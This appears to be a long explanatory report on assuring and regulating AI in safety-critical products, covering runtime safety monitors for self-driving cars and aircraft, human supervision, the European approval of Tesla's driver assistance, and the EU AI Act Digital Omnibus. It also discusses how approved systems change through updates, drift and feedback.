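Suppose that a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) with an obstacle 30 metres ahead, and the AI proposes speeding up to 17. The monitor calculates the stopping distance:

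stopping distance = v·t + v²/(2b)

Here v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes act, and b is the deceleration. With a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the car needs about 26 metres to stop from 15 metres per second, but about 33 metres to stop from 17 metres per second. The monitor therefore rejects the proposal. A reviewer can check this formula in a few minutes, and it applies no matter how the AI arrived at its proposal.

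This works best when the monitor doesn't need AI. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check its position, and a conventional guidance system can take over if it strays.

Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for aircraft collision avoidance that pair a neural network with a table of corrections. The software looks in the table first and runs the network only if it finds no entry. In the vertical version, which advises pilots to climb or descend, the network gave the wrong advice at roughly 800,000 of 36 million points, and the table corrected all of these errors. Even a poor network would be acceptable with a larger table, which would take more memory but keep the listed points just as safe. The corrections already take up more than 99% of the vertical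 version's 223 megabytes, although the whole system still fits on current flight computers.

The combined system produced advice in less than a tenth of a millisecond on a desktop workstation, and an aircraft needs new advice only about once a second. Real positions rarely fall exactly on a listed point, so the software rounds them to the nearest one. The guarantee, however, does not cover the effects of rounding.

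For tasks without a complete table of right answers, such as recognising pedestrians, Adelard proposes a looser architecture. It combines monitors of three types:

- Environment monitors check whether the AI component's inputs and surroundings are within the range it was designed for.
- Health monitors look for signs of trouble inside the component, such as low confidence in an answer.
- Behaviour monitors check its outputs against fixed limits, such as the range of movement of a robot arm.

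Adelard distinguishes a region where the system is safe from one where it is effective, and recommends keeping normal operation where the two overlap. A small departure may need no action if the system can recover on its own. If the system becomes unsafe or stops working properly, a monitor has to intervene.

Adelard proposes a design without testing a working system, and is frank about the design's weaknesses. An instruction such as "use only in good light" is easy to write, but software may be unable to judge from an image whether the light is good enough. Adelard advises against relying heavily on monitors to detect inputs unlike the training data. It also warns that a model's stated confidence is not a probability, and that a health monitor often depends on the model it is supposed to check. Behaviour monitors are more dependable, but strict limits can remove much of the benefit of using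 AI. They suit a system that adjusts one valve better than one that plans long sequences of actions, because nobody can list all the safe sequences. Adelard expects that a monitor for such a planner could react only after the system had entered an unsafe state.

### When the monitor cannot see the danger

The stopping-distance check relies on detecting the obstacle 30 metres ahead. If the car's perception software misses a pedestrian, a monitor that uses the same information will allow the car to go too fast to stop in time. This is hard to avoid in self-driving cars because a separate check usually needs machine learning too.

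Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the problem with an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian wheeling a bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. The car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. Over the next few seconds, the software classified the pedestrian as a vehicle, as "other", as a bicycle, as unknown, and as a bicycle again. Because the classification kept changing, the software never determined where the pedestrian was heading. Bloomfield and Rushby say that carmakers now use better ways of combining sensor data, but that nobody knows how to guarantee the result.

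One alternative is a separate monitor that keeps a wide margin around any solid object without identifying it. Another is a second AI perception system, built differently from the first. If each system misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss only one in 100 million. But a person in dark clothing at night is hard for any camera to detect. If the second system misses one in ten of the pedestrians the first one misses, both will miss one in 100,000, which is 1,000 times as many. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a second system generally helps, but say that no feasible test can establish how independent the errors are.

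Many cars already have a simpler backup, automatic emergency braking, but it is limited to what lies straight ahead and so covers only part of the danger. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, tests by the American Automobile Association found it somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and not at all effective against sideways collisions at junctions.

### False alarms and unsafe stops

A more sensitive monitor catches more dangers but also intervenes more often without cause. Suppose a monitor checks for danger ten times a second and gives a false alarm in one check in a million. Each car will then make a needless emergency stop about once every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, will make about 1,080 such stops daily. If a real emergency occurs once in 10,000 hours of driving, the fleet will have three a day, or one for every 360 false alarms.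 These figures are invented, but the imbalance is typical of rare dangers. Each needless stop may cause a rear-end collision, and the company will be under pressure to make the monitor less sensitive.

Nuclear power stations reduce this problem with layered systems. An ordinary control system runs the plant, and a limitation system brings it back within bounds if it drifts out. A separate shutdown system acts only if both fail to keep the plant safe. The middle layer doesn't have to be perfect, since it is there to make emergency shutdowns rare. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a similar arrangement for cars. If the driving software classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box it can drive over, a basic backup may brake hard at the last moment. A middle layer that treats the box as an unknown obstacle could change lanes earlier.

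A fallback must also leave the system in a safe state. A train can usually stop safely on the track, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop, and an infusion pump that switches itself off may deprive a patient of a drug that keeps them alive. A robotaxi that stops can block an ambulance, as the San Francisco blackout showed. Engineers therefore have to analyse the fallback as a command in its own right and identify when giving it would be dangerous.

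The fallback must also keep working despite the problem that triggers it. Leveson and Thomas describe an airliner with valves to clear smoke from the cabin if a battery malfunctioned. When a battery did malfunction in 2013, the unit that powered the valves shut down as a result, so they could not open. With AI, there may also be no conventional system that can take over the task. Adelard expects that a person will often have to take over instead.

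### Limiting where and how the system operates

Restrictions on use can make the tasks of both the AI component and the monitor easier. A driverless shuttle on its own fenced track does not need to predict what cyclists will do. A robot in a locked cell cannot hit a visitor, whatever its software does. If a camera works poorly in dim light, a factory owner can install more lamps. Burton and McDermid recommend considering how hard a task is to specify and check before allowing it to be automated. They consider it easier to justify confidence in a device that reads speed-limit signs and warns the driver than in one that must recognise pedestrians in a city.

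Limiting speed is especially useful because it reduces harm from causes nobody has identified. A car travelling at 30 km/h has 36% of the kinetic energy it has at 50 km/h, and its software and any supervisor have more time to react.

Developers can then widen the limits as evidence accumulates. Adelard advises starting with AI that has no safety function, and trying out assurance methods on systems with limited control before attempting full autonomy. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a statistical version called bootstrapping. Developers begin with strong evidence that the system is safe enough for a first period of use. If no failure occurs in that period, confidence in the next one grows. Early users face a higher estimated risk than later ones, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider this ethical because the risk must be acceptable from the start.

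The faster a fleet expands, the less its past safety record shows about future risk. If ten vehicles operate for a year without a serious failure, their record may support another year with ten vehicles, but a fleet of 1,000 would cover the same amount of driving in less than four days. Each new city or type of road also makes the earlier record weaker evidence. Fleet size can matter too, because the queue for remote assistance in San Francisco depended on how many cars needed help at once. A sensible restriction might therefore limit the number of vehicles per assistant on duty, as well as list permitted streets.

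Restrictions have two main weaknesses. First, the system must detect when it is about to leave its permitted conditions, and sudden fog or a flooded road may give it no safe option. Second, limits on place and weather do not protect against dangers that arise in ordinary conditions. The Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026, for example, was in clear daylight and within the company's service area.

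### Preparing for what nobody foresaw

Burton and McDermid argue that complex automated systems need both robustness, the ability to cope with foreseen events, and resilience, the ability to absorb unforeseen ones. A heater that keeps ice off a camera makes a car robust against a known problem. A control that lets firefighters move a stranded car by hand adds resilience, because it helps whether the car was stopped by a power cut, a software update or something new.

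Resilience is harder to specify than robustness because engineers cannot test how a system responds to events they have not imagined, but they can still look for early warnings. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a car that is supposed to stay at least a metre from pedestrians. If it repeatedly comes closer without hitting anyone, something in the design or the safety case is probably wrong, and the company can investigate before anyone is injured. Some researchers propose a second program that adjusts the main system as its surroundings change. Burton and McDermid point out that this program would have to recognise hazards missing from the main system's model, so the original difficulty would remain.

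Bloomfield and Rushby use "resilience" more narrowly, to mean recovery after an unsafe failure, such as changing a railway's signals after a crash. They note that this strategy suits new technology when people can tolerate some failures and learn from them, but not when a single failure would be irreversible.

### How well people supervise automation

Companies often respond to these gaps by having a person supervise the system. The Uber car in Arizona had an operator behind the wheel whose job was to take over if the software made a mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator had been distracted by a mobile phone during the trip, and that the company had done too little to counter the complacency that comes with watching an automated system.

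Bloomfield and Rushby regard such lapses as typical. Citing earlier research, they say people tend either to ignore automation or to trust it completely. Adelard describes how each habit develops. An operator who sees a system handle easy cases well may trust it with hard ones, or keep trusting it after its surroundings change. An operator who receives many false alarms may ignore a real one. These accounts explain why supervision fails but do not measure how often it does.

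Supervisors who are paying attention can still misdiagnose a fault. In January 1989 a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737, and smoke entered the cabin. The pilots knew that cabin air came from the right engine on older models, so they concluded that the right engine was at fault and shut it down. Several instruments correctly indicated a problem in the left engine, which later failed, and 47 people died in the crash. The pilots were alert and trained, and no AI was involved. Faults in a learned system are harder to diagnose, because the system may give a wrong answer that looks entirely plausible.

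Better automation also gives supervisors less practice. If a system makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours, someone who watches it for 2,000 hours a year will see one about every five years. A supervisor who catches nine out of ten cuts the rate of uncaught mistakes to one in 100,000 hours, but would have to catch 999 out of 1,000 to reach the European target of one hazardous event in ten million hours.

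Human oversight is more useful when people have time to check the AI's decisions. Adelard considers human approval of important decisions the most realistic option for nuclear sites, and recommends giving the person responsible records of what the system did and a way to return it to an earlier state. It also asks whether operators will have the time and knowledge to spot errors, particularly if a company adopted AI to work faster or employ less skilled staff. An engineer may have hours to examine an AI's maintenance plan, but someone supervising a self-driving car may have only a second or two to notice a mistake, understand it and brake.

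## What do regulators examine before approval, and what do they miss?

Regulators rarely observe much of a product's behaviour directly. They read what the maker submits, watch or repeat some of its tests, and compare the results with rules written mostly for earlier products. How much they examine depends on the industry. An American carmaker can put a new model on the road without prior approval, while an aircraft maker has to show which requirement each piece of critical software serves.

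| Arrangement | Who examines the product before use | Main evidence | Unforeseen behaviour that can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| US road vehicles: self-certification | The maker | The maker's own checks against federal standards for equipment and crash protection | Driving decisions that no standard covers |
| US medical devices: review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | FDA staff | The maker's studies, often a comparison with an older device | Errors that appear with other scanners, patients or working habits |
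| EU products: conformity assessment or type approval | The maker, a private "notified body" or a national vehicle authority, depending on the product | The maker's technical file and tests, plus official tests for vehicles | Combinations of functions outside the tests, and users who come to rely on the product too much |
| Civil aviation: certification | The aviation authority, which delegates many checks to the maker's staff | Requirements traced to code and tests, plus flight tests | Wrong or missing requirements, and wrong assumptions about pilots |
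| British nuclear power: safety case | The site operator, then the nuclear regulator | A structured argument and the evidence behind it | Hazards that the argument leaves out |

### Five ways of letting a product into use

American carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lamps and seat belts, and the protection of people in a crash. NHTSA can later test cars, demand records and order recalls, but it does not approve designs beforehand, so Waymo needed no federal approval for its August 2025 release. The standards were developed around human drivers, and none of the traditional ones tests whether driving software stops for a school bus. Checking Waymo's cars against them would therefore not have exposed the problem. Some states, including California, require their own permits for driverless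 cars.

The FDA reviews most AI-based medical devices before sale. The usual route, 510(k), requires the maker to show that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk take another route, and the riskiest normally need clinical trials. Makers of software that marks possible tumours typically submit a test on stored scans with known diagnoses. The FDA's reviewers can question that test but seldom run their own, so they depend on the maker's choice of hospitals and equipment. The retina models in D'Amour's experiment could all have looked equally good in such a test, even though their performance diverged on images from an unfamiliar camera.

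Comparison with an older device can also allow performance to decline over successive approvals. For example, reviewers might accept any new device whose tumour detection rate is at most two percentage points below its predecessor's. If the original device finds 95% of tumours, the fifth successor may find only 85%, although each passed its comparison. This invented case is close to the worst possible, because reviewers can refuse a device whose absolute performance is poor.

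In the EU, makers of low-risk products usually assess them themselves. Riskier products, including many medical devices, need assessment by a notified body, a private organisation that a government has authorised and the maker pays. Vehicles need type approval, which means a national authority examines one example of a design before the maker sells copies. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, issues about 50,000 type approvals a year for whole vehicles and components, or roughly 200 every working day, so few can get more than a brief look.

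Aviation regulators examine the software itself most closely. If a program's failure could destroy an aircraft, its developers must trace each requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it. They must also trace the code back to the requirements, which exposes any function that nobody asked for. This method protects well against unintended behaviour in conventional code, but nobody can trace a learned component this way, and tracing cannot show that the requirements are right. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the system that pushed the nose down relied on a single sensor at a time, and Boeing expected pilots to recognise and correct a malfunction within seconds. During development, Boeing also increased how far the system could move the tail surface, by about fourfold. An international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that the US aviation regulator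 had known too little about the system to assess it independently.

Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, requires the company that runs a site to argue in a safety case that its plant is safe. The regulator's specialists then examine the parts that matter most. This suits unusual technology, since the company can't rely on meeting a checklist written for something else. However, people who want a product approved usually write the argument for it. The best-known warning is the RAF Nimrod that caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the team behind the aircraft's safety case had missed the fire hazard because they assumed the aircraft was safe after 30 years of flying.

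Accident figures cannot show which arrangement works best. Airliners have an excellent safety record, but trained pilots, regular maintenance and thorough accident investigations contribute to it alongside certification. Robotaxis also encounter far more varied surroundings than reactors do. Arrangements are easier to compare when two of them have recently applied to the same company.

### Tesla's driver assistance in Europe

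RDW approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on 10 April 2026, after examining it for more than 18 months. The system steers, brakes and overtakes, and drivers may take their hands off the wheel. Legally it is still driver assistance. The driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at once, and the car monitors whether they do.

The system did not fit the existing rules, so RDW used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle regulation, an exemption procedure for new technology. The applicant must show that the technology is at least as safe as the current requirements demand. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, listed the departures from those requirements. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel on ordinary roads as well as motorways, and the car could match the speed of other traffic when it could not reliably determine the speed limit. Some rules also did not apply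 properly to an "end-to-end" system, in which one learned model does the work of several separate functions.

RDW compared test cars running the system in Europe with recent Teslas that lacked it. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the evidence included 1.8 million kilometres driven with the system. RDW also made more than 1,000 test runs of its own over more than 3,000 hours, on tracks and public roads, some in extreme weather. Its data experts checked how Tesla had collected and analysed its figures. No US regulator examines a car nearly as closely before sale.

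Even so, 1.8 million kilometres is only about 1.1 million miles, and it takes around four million miles without an injury to show that a car matches the human injury rate. The distance alone therefore could not show that serious crashes would be rare. RDW may have relied on more frequent events, such as hard braking, but it does not name its measures in its explanation. It reports that nearly 40,000 cars had since covered 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", but does not define "relevant". At the American death rate, human drivers would be expected to cause about 0.16 deaths over that distance, so an absence of deaths is weak evidence about the risk of one.

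When RDW announced the approval, it called the system safer than other driver assistance systems. In its later explanation, it called the system "at least as safe", which is closer to what Article 39 requires.

The loudest objection concerned speed. Drivers could set the system to exceed the limit it had detected by up to 50%, so a car on an 80 km/h road could travel at 120 km/h, with two and a quarter times the kinetic energy it would have at the limit. The Swedish Transport Administration, which runs the country's roads, objected to automated systems that "systematically exceed legal speed limits". GoAuto (2026) reported that it wanted the feature removed and advised a vote against EU-wide approval if it was not. The Swedish Transport Agency, a separate body, represents Sweden in that vote. Claims Journal (2026) reported that the agency had also raised concerns with Tesla and RDW but had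 not yet decided Sweden's position.

Tesla argued that drivers need the margin when the system misreads a speed limit, and that a car keeping strictly to the limit can disrupt faster traffic. Both claims are plausible, but Traficom pointed out that the same margin allows deliberate speeding. According to Just Auto, an Estonian official shared the worry about speed but said Estonia had approved the system because drivers remain responsible.

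In November, RDW approved changes requested by Tesla that cut the speed margin from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The setting now returns to zero whenever the car starts, and Tesla has renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. Germany had made the new name and the 10% cap its conditions for voting in favour, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026). The cap only partly meets the Swedish road administration's demand, since a driver can still set the car to exceed the speed limit.

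This dispute was about a setting described in the owner's manual, and reviewers are good at catching problems of that kind. Traficom's other questions, which were harder to answer, concerned behaviour that nobody specified. The manual warns that the car may suddenly make unexpected manoeuvres, and Traficom called the driver's supervision the system's primary means of managing risk. But the system can react faster than a person, so the driver has to foresee its mistakes. A driver whose hands are off the wheel must first grab it, perhaps while it is turning. If that takes one extra second at 100 km/h, the car travels another 28 metres. Traficom also asked about worn vehicles, situations missing from the training data, and overtaking on hilly, winding roads.

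Finland recognised the Dutch approval on 10 November, after the changes. EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026) reported that Traficom still warned that snow, slush, dirt and complex traffic could interfere with the system. The agency thought the timing would give customers a chance to learn the system before the hardest part of winter. These drivers will therefore supply some of the evidence about winter driving that no test programme can fully provide.

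The EU as a whole has not decided whether to approve Tesla's self-driving technology. According to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026), the responsible committee met twice without voting, and the Commission moved the next meeting from 1 to 15 December. The *Q&A* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation in Brussels, describes a vote that day only as possible. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. Jakobi, in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, wrote on 2 December that the Commission was preparing a draft decision and that all the parties still considered further technical changes necessary. Jakobi counts twelve states that recognise the Dutch approval, most recently Italy. If the draft fails, the national approvals lapse after six months.

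### The Cybercab

Tesla itself certified that its Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, met the federal standards, and then began to use it on American streets. Holt (2026) reported in September, in *Tesla's Cybercab is under federal investigation almost immediately after hitting the streets*, that regulators had since opened a review of the process and data behind that certification. NHTSA sent Tesla 21 questions. Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, found no information in the public version of Tesla's answer.

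Some of the standards assume equipment that a driverless car lacks, so NHTSA has good reason to ask how Tesla applied them. But the review concerns whether the car complies with those standards, so Tesla could satisfy NHTSA completely without showing much about how the software behaves at a dark traffic signal or beside a school bus.

The European process gave regulators time to object before most drivers could use the system, and it produced a lower speed margin without anyone having to show that the old one had caused a crash. Under self-certification, NHTSA had to start asking questions when the cars were already in use. The comparison is imperfect because a supervised system and a driverless taxi carry different risks. RDW also warns that the American and European versions of Tesla's driver assistance differ too much to compare directly. Outside experts cannot check the evidence in either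 case.

### The maker holds the evidence

A carmaker has the recordings from its test vehicles, the simulator, the model and the engineers who understand them. A regulator can run its own tests, as RDW did, but it usually needs the carmaker's help to decide what to test and to interpret the results. This gives the carmaker some influence over how thorough the examination is.

*Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) describes emails that Reuters obtained about Tesla's dealings with RDW, the Dutch regulator. In November 2024, a Tesla employee told RDW that the company's leaders would "measure the goodwill" of the regulator by whether vehicle tests began that month. In April 2025, Tesla objected to a €365,000 bill for five months of work and said it would withhold payment until it received an hour-by-hour account of the staff involved. A week later,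 someone at RDW invited Tesla to suggest how the authority might reduce its effort. Tesla also argued that RDW should accept its test reports without sending an inspector to watch the tests, and RDW offered to follow some of them remotely.

The emails show RDW negotiating the extent of its examination with the company it was examining. They do not prove that RDW missed a danger. Companies commonly dispute bills, remote observation can be adequate, and RDW's 3,000 hours of testing suggest that it kept a good deal of independence. The EU's rule that carmakers pay for the review spares taxpayers the cost, but it also gives the company a reason to argue about every visit.

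Statistics from the maker need particular care. In June, Reuters reported that Tesla had given European regulators misleading safety figures from the United States. The figures compared crashes severe enough to set off an airbag in cars using the system with a national rate that included minor crashes. Suppose two equally safe fleets each have ten crashes per million miles, two of which set off an airbag. Comparing the two airbag crashes in one fleet with all ten crashes in the other would make the first look 80% safer. Tesla also compared its cars with an American fleet whose average age is more than 12 years, although newer cars are safer anyway. NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026) reported that RDW denied Tesla had provided misleading data. RDW has also said it did not rely on Tesla's figures for its approval.

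Nobody outside the authorities can judge that answer, because the assessment is secret. Kirkham and Mannes (2026) described the secrecy for Reuters in *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret*. The details here come from a Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *特斯拉施压，欧洲监管机构对FSD安全测评数据保密* (2026). Tesla asked RDW in April 2025 to confirm that it would "never" publish the documents. RDW says it decided on its own to withhold them, to protect commercial secrets. Six other European regulators, including those of Germany, Denmark and Norway, also refuse to release test data. Oliver Carsten, a professor of transport safety at the University of Leeds, argued that the tests and results should be public.

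Makers can have legitimate secrets, such as the design of a model, and regulators in other countries may see what the public cannot. But secrecy about which situations RDW tested prevents outside specialists from pointing out missing ones, a check that would cost regulators nothing. American crash reports have similar gaps. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Teslas that had stopped in moving freeway traffic with driver assistance engaged before other vehicles hit them from behind. Tesla blacked out the account of each crash, the software version and the operating area. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether the crashes have a common cause that European reviewers should look for.

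### A fixed product with a stated function

Regulators usually write approval rules on the assumption that a product has a list of functions that an examiner can test one at a time. Older driver assistance systems suit this approach because one function keeps the car in its lane, another controls the distance to the car in front, and each has its own limits and tests.

An end-to-end model has no such boundaries. The same parameters influence lane keeping, speed and overtaking, so a model that passes a separate test of each may still behave differently when a situation calls for all three. Testers can add combined situations, but they can no longer use the rule to identify which combinations matter. This is presumably why the Dutch approval needed exemptions from rules written for what Traficom calls "separate parallel systems or functions".

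Examiners also assume that the product they tested is the one that people will use. Lambert reports that when Tesla resisted a meeting about its wireless updates, an RDW employee replied that the authority did not wish to "dive too deep in technical details". RDW judged that the speed changes in November required no amendment to the existing approval. That seems reasonable for a lower limit on speed, but retraining a model is a different kind of change, and regulators are developing separate rules for such updates.

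A system's stated function also determines which rules apply to it. Tesla's system counts as driver assistance because a person is responsible for supervising it, so the approval depends on how ordinary drivers behave after months of uneventful trips. In a letter to transport ministers, ETSC asked whether RDW had assessed drivers' over-reliance in everyday use and not only on a test track. Over-reliance is an emergent behaviour of the car and driver together. Examiners cannot easily reproduce it, even in 3,000 hours of testing, because they are expecting mistakes and do not form the habits of a commuter who has seen none for months.

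### Responsibility divided among several bodies

Several authorities oversaw the area where the queue for Waymo's remote assistants formed. NHTSA handles vehicle defects. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for driverless cars, and the state's Public Utilities Commission regulates their passenger services. The city manages its streets and emergency services, and an electricity company runs the substation that caught fire. Approval of one car would not have covered the whole service.

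The school bus incident of 12 January crossed even more boundaries. The bus was in Texas, the remote assistant was in Michigan, and the maker had just repaired the software under a federal recall. A vehicle engineer might treat the assistant's answer as a staffing matter, and a labour inspector would have no reason to examine the question the car sent. Both could do their jobs properly without either examining the exchange between the car and the assistant.

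Denmark's road authority says drivers who use Tesla's driver-assistance system are fully responsible for keeping to the speed limit, according to Just Auto. The driver is therefore liable for a speeding fine, but may not be able to notice a misread limit in time. That depends partly on Tesla's choices about displays and warnings. If the approving authority relies on the driver to catch the system's errors, and the traffic police hold the driver responsible for them, both may miss a weakness in the design.

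A single regulator could examine the whole service, including the vehicles, staff and emergency plans. Aviation comes closest, since the same national authority normally certifies aircraft, licenses airlines and pilots, and oversees maintenance. Even there, Boeing's assumptions about pilots proved wrong. A single regulator would also need experts in every part of the service, and a city would still know more about its fire routes than a national agency. Sharing information between authorities may be more practical than merging them, provided somebody is assigned to look for problems that fall between their areas.

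### Late standards and the Digital Omnibus

The EU's AI Act of 2024 was supposed to fill some of these gaps. It puts extra duties on makers of high-risk AI systems, such as managing risks, controlling the quality of training data, keeping logs and arranging human oversight. Makers can show compliance most easily by following technical standards, which are more detailed than the law, but those standards were not ready in time.

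The EU therefore changed the law with the Digital Omnibus on AI, which it published on 24 July 2026:

- Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.
- Duties for high-risk AI embedded in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.
- Requirements for AI in machinery move to the EU's Machinery Regulation.

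The second date does not apply to every embedded product, because the Act sorts product laws into two lists. The high-risk duties apply directly to products covered by the first list, including medical devices, lifts and toys. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products covered by the second, such as cars, trains and civil aircraft. For these, the Commission has to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under each sector's own laws. Makers of robotaxis and airliners therefore face no general AI Act deadline in August 2028. They have to follow vehicle or aviation law, and the effect of the AI Act depends on when the Commission next changes that law.

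Machinery has now moved from the first list to the second, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Machinery law will therefore set the AI requirements for products such as a factory controller that uses a trained model to slow a robot arm near people. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, a German body that represents workplace safety interests in standard-setting, describes this change as a late amendment that "long remained contentious". The Commission still has to write the new requirements, but the Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, already requires an outside assessment of certain safety components that keep learning.

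European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the delay to the need to have standards and support in place first. Without standards, two companies might interpret "appropriate" human oversight quite differently, and notified bodies would have no common measure for assessing either. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to request standards that cover both the AI Act and existing product laws, so that a maker can follow a single set. Parliament adopted the text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

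Digital-rights groups had opposed the Commission's original proposal as a retreat from protections already agreed. During the delay, products with the weaknesses that the duties address will remain on sale. According to Orrick, stand-alone systems marketed before the new date are exempt unless somebody substantially modifies them afterwards, so the delay also increases the number of exempt systems. Missing standards are a good reason to postpone duties that depend on them, but a weaker reason to postpone basic duties such as keeping a log that investigators can read after an accident. Existing product laws still apply, so AI-based medical devices will be examined before 2028.

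The Omnibus also narrows the term "safety component", which decides whether an AI component in a product counts as high-risk. AI that only assists users or improves performance no longer qualifies automatically, but it still does if its "failure or malfunction" would endanger people. Although this exempts many harmless features, the wording suits parts that break better than harm from interactions. For example, software might save a radiologist time by putting the quickest scans first. A reviewer who considers only failure would let it through, because if it fails, the list returns to order of arrival and nobody is harmed. But if it works as intended, patients with complicated scans wait longest, and some of them may be the most urgent.

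### The Collingridge dilemma

Regulators could write standards earlier, but they would then know less about the technology. This problem is called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but cannot foresee its harmful effects. By the time those effects are clear, companies, users and laws have adapted to the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

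Waymo's confirmation requests followed this pattern. When the company had a few cars, it could have changed the procedure easily, but it had no sign that it needed to. By the time of the blackout, it was running a public service with hundreds of cars in the city.

Software updates make part of the dilemma easier to manage. Tesla can lower a speed margin in cars it has already sold, and Waymo updated its whole fleet in under two weeks once it had a fix for the school bus problem. A carmaker that found a weak axle after selling 3,000 cars would need far longer to repair them. But an update cannot restore a driver's habit of watching the road, or quickly undo a law that permits hands-off driving.

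Europe is close to changing its rules for all manufacturers. Traficom explains that if the Commission authorises Tesla's exemption, it must then adapt the general rules to the new technology, which takes about two years. Every manufacturer can then use them. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) objects to allowing hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads on the basis of one national approval. ETSC had already complained in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) that the system seemed to go beyond even the planned amendments to the relevant UN regulation. RDW's evidence concerns one maker's cameras, driver monitoring and training data, so it is of little use in judging how safely another company would build a system under the same rule.

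Collingridge's advice was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct if they prove wrong. The Dutch approval partly fits this advice because it is provisional, other countries can choose whether to recognise it, and Tesla reports to RDW every month instead of every year. A general rule open to all carmakers would be much harder to withdraw, so the committee's vote matters more for the cars that other companies have yet to design than for the Teslas already on Dutch roads.

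## Can approval cover a system that will change?

An approval rests on tests of one version of a product under the conditions of that time. Afterwards, the maker updates the software, hospitals buy new scanners, and doctors get used to the product. A regulator could demand a new application after every change, but that would delay repairs as well as risky changes. It could instead approve some later changes before anyone has built or tested them.

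### Five sources of change

A product's behaviour can change after approval in five ways:

- **Software updates:** the maker changes the model, its settings or the software around it.
- **Continued learning:** an adaptive model goes on adjusting its parameters to the data it meets in use.
- **Drift:** patients, equipment or surroundings change while the model stays the same.
- **User habits:** people come to rely on the product more or less than they did at first.
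- **Feedback:** people act on the model's output, and their actions alter the data that the model later receives.

Updates and continued learning change the product itself. Drift, habits and feedback can make an unchanged product more dangerous, so a rule that applies only when the maker changes something will not cover those cases.

An update can improve what its makers measure and damage something else. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which researchers changed only a language model's prompt, its standing instructions. The new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence, as scored by another AI model, by 24.7 percentage points. But correct diagnoses fell by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model, which a team looking only at the overconfidence score would have missed.

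There is little clinical evidence on continued learning, because regulators have rarely allowed it. Every AI-based device that the FDA had reviewed by 2020 was locked, according to an article by Gerke and colleagues excerpted in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence as a medical device* (2021).

Drift can be sudden. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), Wong and colleagues counted the alerts from a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When the pandemic arrived, the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, but the model gave 43% more alerts, or about 2.2 times as many per patient. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since the remaining patients were sicker, and the study did not measure accuracy. But the University of Michigan's hospital found so many of them false that it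 switched the model off in April 2020. The model was not an FDA-cleared device, but a cleared one could drift in the same way.

The best-known evidence on whether AI changes doctors' habits comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out growths during the examination. They compared examinations done without the software before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The comparison was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall. If the loss of skill is real, a hospital whose software breaks down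 could find fewer adenomas than it did before buying the product.

Feedback is harder to notice, because a model that helps patients can distort the data used to train its next version. Suppose 100 patients arrive with a certain warning sign, and 40 of them would die without extra care. A model flags all 100, and the extra care saves 30 of the 40. The hospital's records now show only 10 deaths among them. If the maker trains the next version on those records, the new model may rate the sign as a minor risk and stop flagging it, and 40 of the next 100 such patients would then die.

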